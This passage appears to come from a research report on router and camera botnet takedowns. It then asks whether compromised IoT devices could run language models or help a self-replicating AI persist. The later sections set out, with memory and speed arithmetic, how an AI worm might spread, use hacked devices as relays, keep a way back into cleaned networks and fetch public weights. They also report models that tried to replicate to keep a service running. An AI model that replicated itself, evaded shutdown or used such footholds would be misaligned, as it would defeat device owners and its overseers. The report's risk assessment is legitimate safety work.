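In two later operations, the FBI itself removed malware from routers, with a court's permission. The first targeted the KV botnet, which Chinese state hackers used to hide attacks on critical infrastructure. In December 2023, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices and blocked their contact with the botnet. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates.

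When the Justice Department announced the FBI's operation against the KV botnet in January 2024, it warned that restarting a router would undo the protection and, without other changes, leave it open to reinfection. The KV malware ran only in working memory, so a restart would have removed it anyway. The operation therefore kept routers clean only until their next restart, a few weeks at most for a router that restarts once a month. In November 2024, the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard reported that the hackers were rebuilding the botnet from the same kinds of outdated routers.

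Criminals installed Moobot, a Mirai variant, on Ubiquiti routers that still had their factory passwords, and Russian military intelligence then used the routers for spying. In January 2024, the FBI deleted the malicious files from hundreds of these routers and changed their firewall rules to block remote management. The Justice Department said owners could undo the firewall change through the router's settings or by a factory reset, but did not mention an ordinary restart.

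The Moobot operation therefore went further than the one against KV. As long as the owner left the rule in place, nobody could use the factory password to log in to the router from outside, so the router was no longer part of the vulnerable pool. A factory reset would remove the rule and restore the old password, but it was one of the steps that researchers recommended to customers in the walled garden trials.

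The FBI did not reach every infected router. The security firm Trend Micro reported in May 2024 that Moobot's operator had moved some of the remaining bots to a new command server. Neither this report nor SecurityScorecard's finding shows how many of the cleaned routers were infected again, because an operator can also rebuild a botnet with routers that the FBI never touched. The same uncertainty applies to the Mozi bots that researchers counted after Mozi's 2023 shutdown.

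### Fixing the flaw

When Deutsche Telekom updated its routers in November 2016, it said that attackers had failed to install their malware and that the attempts had made the routers crash. If so, the routers that went offline were never bots, and the update did more to restore service than to clean up infections. People often cite the update, however, as a case of one company dismantling a botnet.

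The Eircom and TalkTalk cases are better evidence that an update can reduce the number of infected devices. Mirai infections on both networks had fallen back about two weeks after the same wave of attacks began, apparently because devices were patched promptly. No other large group of infected devices in this comparison disappeared so quickly and stayed away for the rest of the measurements.

A provider that manages its customers' routers can fix them as long as it has a working update and can send it. This doesn't work for a camera that the customer bought in a shop, because the provider can't update it.

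Kimwolf is a partial parallel. A proxy service can stop its customers from reaching home networks by changing its own systems, without touching the TV boxes. IPIDEA did this on December 27, 2025. Synthient published its disclosure a few days later, which KrebsOnSecurity writes slowed Kimwolf's spread somewhat. But other botnets soon copied Kimwolf's method, and Labovitz reports that many proxy endpoints still have the weakness.

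Blocking the route of infection also does not remove existing infections. According to Labovitz, most of the compromised home devices remained compromised because other attackers had already installed their own backdoors. Restarting a TV box may not remove malware installed at the factory, and resetting the box could restore it. Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* relays advice that owners wipe or destroy infected TV boxes.

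### Disabling the device

BrickerBot, which security researchers noticed in April 2017, broke into vulnerable devices and tried to make them unusable by overwriting their storage. Its author, who called himself Janit0r, said this would protect the internet from Mirai. When he announced his retirement in December 2017, he claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, about 17 times as many as Mirai had infected at its peak. Nobody has confirmed that number.

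Ullrich judged in August 2017 that programs like BrickerBot were ineffective. He wrote that most of these devices may stop responding for a while after their storage is overwritten, but work again after a reboot. A device that recovers returns to the network with the same password, so BrickerBot would have achieved no more than a restart. Ullrich did not publish tests of BrickerBot on different models. Brierley and colleagues later found that storage differs a lot between devices, so some models may have failed permanently.

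Permanently damaging a device would remove it from the pool of vulnerable devices, but the owner might replace it with another cheap one that was just as vulnerable. The owner would also lose a camera or, if the device was a router, internet access, and would not necessarily learn why.

Counts of Mirai infections fell in 2017. SecurityScorecard found 184,258 infected addresses in the year to July 2017 and 34,062 between July and September, according to The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017). The periods differ in length, and both include July. The monthly averages, about 15,400 and 11,400, show a much smaller fall. This comparison is still rough, because a device that stays infected for a year counts only once in the longer period.

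BrickerBot's author could claim credit for the decline. Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners argued instead that Mirai botnets stayed small because XiongMai recorders kept restarting and rival operators raced to reinfect them. That would limit the size of each botnet but would not by itself reduce the total number of infected devices. Filtering by internet providers could have reduced the total. All three factors were present in 2017, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

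### Telling the effect of a takedown from everything else

Police tend to act when a botnet is at its largest and most damaging, but botnets often shrink from their peak without any police action. Hajime lost more than half its bots within a few weeks in May 2018, and the researchers studying it reported no takedown. If police had seized a few servers in the middle of that month, the operation would have looked very successful even if it had no effect.

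A botnet's recovery after a takedown is just as easy to misread, because the number of infected devices may already have been rising, as it was throughout the year before the March 2026 seizures. Even if the seizures slowed that growth considerably, the total could still have gone up. To estimate their effect, researchers would have to know how many devices would have been infected without the seizures.

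Comparing the four botnets that US authorities disrupted with Cecilio, the linked botnet they did not, could overstate the effect of the seizures. Cecilio may have picked up devices that the other four lost, in which case the takedown itself would have made it grow and widened the difference. The same problem arises whenever the botnets being compared draw on the same pool of vulnerable devices. Comparing separate pools, or whole countries, would reduce it.

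Internet providers are a more promising basis for comparison because they can act at different times. Labovitz describes a Latin American provider that began blocking its customers' traffic to known command servers on May 7, 2026, and immediately saw outgoing attack traffic drop by about a terabit per second. A drop that sudden, on the day of the intervention, is hard to attribute to anything else. This example covers a single provider, chosen by the company that sells the filter, but other providers could repeat the test by turning filters on first in randomly chosen parts of their networks.

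The filter stopped attacks but left the devices infected, so the test provides no evidence about reinfection. To measure reinfection, researchers would have to follow individual devices after a takedown. Investigators who seize a domain could start with its logs, because bots keep contacting the domain for as long as they run the old malware. The logs would show which addresses were still infected in the following weeks. With help from the internet providers that assigned those addresses, researchers could check how many of the same households later had devices that joined another botnet.

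## Whether these devices can run a language model, and what that means for AI persistence

Botnets often come back after a takedown because the vulnerable devices are still online. A self-replicating AI system, which copies itself to new computers and whose copies do the same, might be just as hard to remove if it could use these devices. Hacked cameras and routers could either run the AI or support an AI that runs somewhere else.

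The AI systems in question are language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are a very large set of stored numbers. Inference means running a trained model. An agent is a program that carries out the commands a model writes and returns the results to it, so the model can work through a task in many steps.

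### How large a model fits in memory

The weights take up

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often store each parameter of a language model in 16 bits, but they can round it to 4 bits with only a modest loss of accuracy. One billion parameters then take 0.5 GB. A camera with 64 MB of memory could hold at most 128 million parameters, and only if nothing else, including the operating system, used that memory.

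Some new cameras have that little memory. HiSilicon's *Hi3516CV610 超高清智慧视觉SoC* (2024), the data sheet for a recent camera chip, lists versions with 64 or 128 MB built in and others that accept up to 512 MB of separate memory. The company's older chips had similar limits, with 256 MB listed in *Hi3516C Professional HD IP Camera SoC* (2012) and 512 MB in a data sheet for a later chip (HiSilicon, 2014). Makers have little reason to pay for more memory than the video needs, so a newer camera isn't necessarily a better host for a language model.

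Other chip makers sell similar products. CNX Software's *SigmaStar SSC33x Camera SoCs are pin-to-pin compatible with Hisilicon Hi3516/Hi3518 processors* describes a chip with two 1 GHz processor cores and 128 or 256 MB of memory. Ambarella's *S6LM product brief* describes a more powerful camera chip with four 64-bit cores running at up to 1 GHz.

| Device | Memory | Largest 4-bit model if nothing else used the memory |
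|---|---|---|
| Camera | 64–512 MB | 0.13–1 billion parameters |
| Home router | 64–512 MB | 0.13–1 billion |
| Video recorder | 128–512 MB | 0.26–1 billion |
| Home storage unit | 256 MB–4 GB | 0.5–8 billion |
| Android TV box | 1–4 GB | 2–8 billion |

The camera figures come from the data sheets. The other rows are rough ranges for common products, not measurements of infected devices.

The real limits are lower than the last column suggests, because the device needs memory for its normal work. If malware uses so much that a camera stops recording, the owner may restart the camera. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model family from Alibaba, needs about 12 kB per token. An agent keeping 8,000 tokens of commands and results in context would need nearly 100 MB for that text alone.

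Permanent storage is also limited. The 2024 HiSilicon chip supports up to 32 MB of the simplest kind of flash memory, or up to 512 MB of another kind. A model with 64 million parameters would fill all 32 MB and leave no room for the firmware. A camera with that much flash would have to download the model again after every restart.

### How fast the device could run it

To produce each token, the processor has to read all of an ordinary language model's weights from memory. The number of tokens per second therefore can't exceed the memory bandwidth (the amount of data the processor can read per second) divided by the size of the weights.

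The SigmaStar chip reads 16 bits from memory at a time, up to 2,133 million times a second, or about 4.3 GB per second. This limits a 128 MB model to 33 tokens per second. The 2012 HiSilicon chip reads about 1.8 GB per second, which limits a 256 MB model to seven tokens per second. Both speeds would be usable, but a weak processor would probably run well below them. A camera's main limitation is that only a very small model fits in its memory.

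Many camera chips now include an AI accelerator, but it doesn't help them run a language model because the limit is memory. HiSilicon advertises 0.5 to 1 trillion operations per second for its 2024 chip. A model with 128 million parameters needs roughly 256 million operations per token, so the slower version could in theory calculate almost 2,000 tokens per second. The memory could not deliver the weights nearly that fast, and the accelerator would not make room for a larger model.

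The device could also leave the weights in flash storage and read them for each token. If the flash delivered 50 MB per second, a 500 MB model would take ten seconds per token. Mixture-of-experts models are faster because they use only part of their weights for each token, but the device still has to store all the weights.

### Measured speeds on small computers

Nobody seems to have published how fast language models run on a typical infected camera or router. The nearest substitutes are single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi, which resemble a good TV box or network storage device more than a camera. *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) tested 25 models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, all quantized to about 4 bits per parameter.

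| Board | Memory | Models around 1 billion parameters | Models with 3 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 4 GB | Usually below 5 tokens/s, often unreliable | Usually below 5 tokens/s, often unreliable |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 GB | 5–15 tokens/s | 2–5 tokens/s for 3 billion |
| Orange Pi 5 Pro | 6 GB | 5–15 tokens/s | 1.5–5 tokens/s |

The smallest model Nguyen and Nguyen tested has 135 million parameters and would take up 67.5 MB, so even this one would not fit in a 64 MB camera. On the Raspberry Pi 4, it produced more than 15 tokens per second. They recommend that board for light tasks, such as interpreting simple commands or summarizing text.

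Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud to Edge*, measured much lower speeds on the Raspberry Pi 5. Without an accelerator, models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters produced fewer than 0.4 tokens per second. This was at least twelve times slower than in Nguyen and Nguyen's study, although both teams used the Ollama runtime on a board with the same amount of memory. The board's memory bandwidth, about 17 GB per second, would allow a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce roughly 23 tokens per second. Renney and colleagues' speeds were only 1–2% of that limit, so something in their set-up may have slowed the models down, and Nguyen and Nguyen's figures are probably closer to what the board can do.

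Renney and colleagues also tested a small $100 module with its own AI accelerator and 4 GB of memory. It produced two to three tokens per second with most models of this size while using about 1.4 watts. If makers put similar parts into TV boxes, more of them could run a model without attracting attention through noise or heat. Current boxes would probably do worse than the Raspberry Pi 4, because cheap ones have slower processor cores and less memory. Heat could slow them further, because an agent would keep the processor busy for hours. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026) warns that sustained heat affects a Raspberry Pi's speed.

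A better TV box or storage unit can therefore run a model with one or two billion parameters, slowly. Most cameras and routers can't.

### What small models can do as agents

A model that fits on a TV box would also have to be good enough to break into other machines. The smallest model to do this and then copy itself in a published test is much too large for a TV box. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the non-profit Palisade Research told agents to break into a server with a planted flaw, copy the model and the agent software to it, and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, excluding runs in which it refused. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 13.5 GB, more than three times the memory of a 4 GB TV box.

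A different test, in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), suggests that much smaller models also lack the coding ability. Hintze asked models to write a short program that trains a new language model, which must then reproduce the program to continue the cycle. Five of nine leading commercial and open models succeeded, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran on local hardware succeeded, although most of those with eight billion parameters or fewer got ten attempts each.

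Writing this program is a different task from hacking, and small models may do better with help. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that the main thing smaller models lack is technical knowledge, which the surrounding software can supply. Their agent software split each attack into phases, kept a record of failed attempts, and gave the model instructions for the kind of flaw it had found. But by "smaller" they meant models that fit on one large graphics processor, compared with the biggest commercial models. We don't know whether the same help would be enough for a model 20 times smaller.

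Hintze's experiments include self-replicating language models that would easily fit in a camera's memory. The largest has about 1.2 million parameters, which take up less than 5 MB even at 32 bits each. It can only reproduce the program that trains its offspring, and the test environment supplied the programming language and started each new generation. A small, self-replicating model therefore can't necessarily spread across a network.

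Speed would be a problem even if a small model were capable enough. Guan and colleagues report that their agent called the model hundreds of times per target. If each target took 300 calls with 500 tokens of output per call, a device producing three tokens per second would need about 14 hours per target, not counting the time to read the input. Half of the Mozi infections in the 2025 measurements ended sooner, within about 10 hours.

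### Could many devices replace one large machine?

A model too large for one camera could perhaps be split across a thousand. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 50 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so 1,000 devices with 50 MB free on each could just hold it. Each device would store one slice of the model, do its part of the calculation and pass the result to the next.

The calculation for each token has to pass through all 1,000 devices. Assuming a hop from one home to another takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 50 seconds and a 500-token answer takes almost seven hours. With Mozi's mean infection lifetime of 48.8 hours, one of the 1,000 devices would drop out about every three minutes, or every three or four tokens. The chain would then stop until another device had received the missing slice.

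Actual performance would be worse than this estimate, which ignores computation time, lost data, slow home upload speeds and devices that can't contact each other directly because they are behind routers. Many cameras also don't have 50 MB free.

Having several devices work on the same layer of the model at once could save some time. A model with 100 layers might then need about 200 exchanges per token instead of 1,000. This would cut the time to about ten seconds per token, though each exchange would have to wait for the slowest device in the group. Longer-lived devices would also help by dropping out less often, but they would be no faster. Mohammed and colleagues found a mean lifetime of 13 days among Mozi's most widely listed bots, and a group of a thousand such devices would lose one about every 19 minutes.

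The devices could also work on up to 1,000 conversations at once, with each device handling a different one at any moment. If they had enough memory for all those conversations, they would produce 20 tokens per second in total. Each conversation would still get only one token every 50 seconds, which is far too slow for an agent that must see the result of one command before choosing the next.

The 80 GB version of Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre graphics processor (GPU), could hold the whole model in very fast memory and produce up to about 40 tokens per second, some 2,000 times as fast as the chain of cameras. According to Air and colleagues, renting one costs $1 to $2 per hour. Anyone who controls 1,000 hacked cameras would do much better to use them to earn a few dollars and rent a GPU.

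TV boxes would make the idea less absurd, because fewer of them would be needed.

| Model and devices | Number of devices | Time per token for hops alone | Average time between dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 50 MB free per device | 1,000 | 50 s | 2.9 minutes |
| 100 billion parameters, 1 GB free per device | 50 | 2.5 s | 59 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters, 1 GB free per device | 14 | 0.7 s | 3.5 hours |

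If each box read 5 GB per second, reading the 27-billion-parameter model's weights would add 2.7 seconds per token, for a total of 3.4 seconds. The 150,000 tokens assumed for one target would then take about six days, and around 40 boxes would drop out and need replacing in that time. The table uses Mozi's lifetimes, but TV boxes may stay infected for more or less time. It also assumes that boxes in different homes can reach each other within 50 milliseconds. None of the tests of self-replicating AI has tried such an arrangement. It would be a very poor way to run a model, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out for TV boxes, as it does for cameras.

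### Which machines self-replicating AI has used in tests

The published tests of self-replicating AI have relied on GPU servers. In their longest demonstrated chain, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. The model spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. The researchers had chosen the targets in advance, planted an easy flaw in each, and made sure each had a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

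The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two such GPUs and about 119 GB of disk space for its weights. Air and colleagues write that finding reachable and exploitable GPU servers is "likely the primary bottleneck" outside the laboratory, but they didn't test that step.

Earlier research mostly tested parts of the process. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers obtaining resources and a model's weights, installing the weights on new computers, and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half the tasks in 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. In 2024, METR, another organisation that tests AI systems, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources on their own and evade shutdown.

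These studies distinguish whether a system can replicate from whether it tries to. AISI measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but reported no spontaneous attempts. In another study, which Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. Air and colleagues' own agents followed instructions, so their success rates measure only ability. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose commercial models they tested, have also given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI treats it as a research topic that doesn't hold up a release.

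#### A worm that included small devices

Guan and colleagues come closest to testing a language model together with IoT devices. They built a worm, a program that spreads between machines without human help, and released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines represented servers, office computers and IoT devices, and each had at least one planted flaw. In seven days, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network.

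The model needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Copies of the worm on machines without a GPU sent queries to a machine that had one and ran the commands it returned. This let the worm spread to and from machines that could not run the model, and a hacked camera might be used in the same way.

The test is limited evidence about real cameras because its "IoT devices" were virtual machines, and the network consisted of Windows and ordinary versions of Linux. The agent software needs a set of programming libraries, and the agent often made mistakes when it tried to install them on minimal systems. A camera with 32 MB of flash might not have room for them, but it could probably still run a much smaller program that only relays commands and results.

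For practical reasons, the main experiments also used a shared pool of GPUs that was always available, so the worm never depended on the GPUs it had captured. In a separate test, the worm installed the model and started a new copy on real GPU machines in 22 of 32 attempts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the experiment and describes it as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. The researchers deliberately left out features for avoiding detection, and the network had no active defences. According to the review, isolating hosts, patching them and revoking stolen logins would still stop the worm from spreading.

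### From botnet persistence to AI persistence

A small, fixed program such as Mozi can persist in a pool of unpatched devices without an operator. Most of those devices can't run a language model, so Mozi's persistence doesn't show that an AI system could persist in the same way.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A fixed program can persist on IoT devices without an operator | Observed in a botnet |
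| A language model can copy itself to vulnerable GPU servers | Observed in tests, on researchers' instructions |
| Machines without a GPU can extend an AI worm's reach | Observed in a virtual network |
| An AI worm can retake machines after a clean-up | Claimed from the worm's design, without a clean-up test |
| An AI system could keep a hold on cameras and routers for years | Inferred from botnets |
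| An AI system could use hacked devices for income or to hide | Inferred from what criminals and state hackers do |

A capable model needs GPU servers, whose owners have more ways to respond than someone with an unpatchable camera, such as installing updates, watching for unusual activity and switching the machine off. An AI system copying itself also leaves traces, such as very large file transfers, a busy GPU and a new inference program. Hintze expects covert spread to be easy to detect for now because current models are so large.

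Owners may still be slow to notice. Air and colleagues point out that companies that work with AI routinely move large models around, so the traces can look normal. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while their agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves to a server they had broken into.

The threshold from the epidemic models applies here. If owners clean an infected GPU server after ten days on average, the AI system persists only if each copy takes over more than one new GPU server in that time. Copying is fast enough for this, but none of the tests measured how often a copy finds another suitable server that it can break into. The AI system could persist without any cameras or routers if such servers are easy to find. If they are rare, hacked cameras might help search for them, since scanning for vulnerable machines needs almost no memory, but the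 cameras would still depend on GPU servers to run the model.

#### What the devices could still do

The devices would play a supporting role. They could relay traffic, as Evooo1Bot's proxies do, so that the machine running the model is harder to trace. They could also take part in DDoS attacks, and the AI system could sell either service to earn money. Criminals already use infected devices in all these ways, but it is an inference that an AI system would do the same.

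Hacked devices might also help an AI system return after a clean-up. Suppose a company wipes its servers but overlooks an infected camera in the same building. A small program on the camera could keep a way into the network open until a model running elsewhere used it again. Guan and colleagues claim more broadly that disabling "any subset of compromised hosts" does not neutralize their worm, because surviving copies can retake cleaned machines. This can't be true of every subset, because if defenders disabled every machine that ran the model, the remaining copies would have no model to query. Five of the network's 33 machines were designated as GPU hosts, so defenders might need to find relatively few.

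If a model is openly available, the surviving program wouldn't have to store its weights. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent noticed that the model was available on the website Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of copying it from the first machine. Only the agent software and its instructions would then have to survive, and they are far smaller than the model. This is the best reason to think a botnet could contribute to AI persistence, since small, fixed programs are the kind these devices can sustain.

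A model that isn't public would be harder to preserve. A botnet could in principle store the weights in pieces, which is less demanding than running the model. About 6,500 devices, roughly the number Mozi had infected at any one time, could hold six copies of a 50 GB model if each had 50 MB to spare. However, most of that space would be working memory, which is erased when a device restarts. Renting ordinary online storage would be easier for an AI system that could pay for it.

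#### Why it might make little difference

If defenders remove every machine that runs the model, the reasoning stops. The remaining bots form an ordinary botnet with fixed instructions, which can't develop new exploits. They could still do damage, but defenders have faced that problem since 2016.

The model might also run on machines that nobody has hacked. Guan and colleagues note that a future worm could steal companies' access keys for commercial AI services, or use their cloud accounts. A camera with a small relay program could then reach a very capable model. The AI company could end this by cancelling the key once somebody noticed the misuse, so removing the model would depend on the provider and hardly at all on the state of the camera.

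An AI system would also have to compete with the botnets that already fight over these devices. It might be better than human operators at finding new exploits, which would help it take devices from them. But if it mostly took over devices that criminals had already infected, the total number of infected devices would change little.

An AI system with money might not need its own botnet, because it could rent capacity from a residential proxy network as any other customer does. Censys, citing Nokia, reports that these networks stayed about the same size after the 2026 takedowns and that their command servers were back to earlier levels within weeks. The lasting supply of vulnerable devices would still matter because it keeps the service available and cheap, but it would matter in the same way to every criminal who wants to hide.

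#### If capable models become small enough

This assessment could change most for TV boxes. Models of a given size are quickly becoming more capable. Air and colleagues tested two successive generations of a model with 35 billion parameters. The older one took full control of the target server in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy of itself. The newer one took full control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%.

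A model with about two billion parameters, about a thirteenth as many as Qwen3.6-27B, would have 1 GB of weights and could run on the better TV boxes. It is unclear how many of Kimwolf's million or more devices had enough memory. If a model that small could do what Qwen3.6-27B does, an AI system could run on devices that are as hard to clean up as today's bots, and their owners would have no GPU bill or security team to alert them. To fit in a 64 MB camera, the model would have to do the same with less than a two-hundredth of Qwen3.6-27B's parameters.
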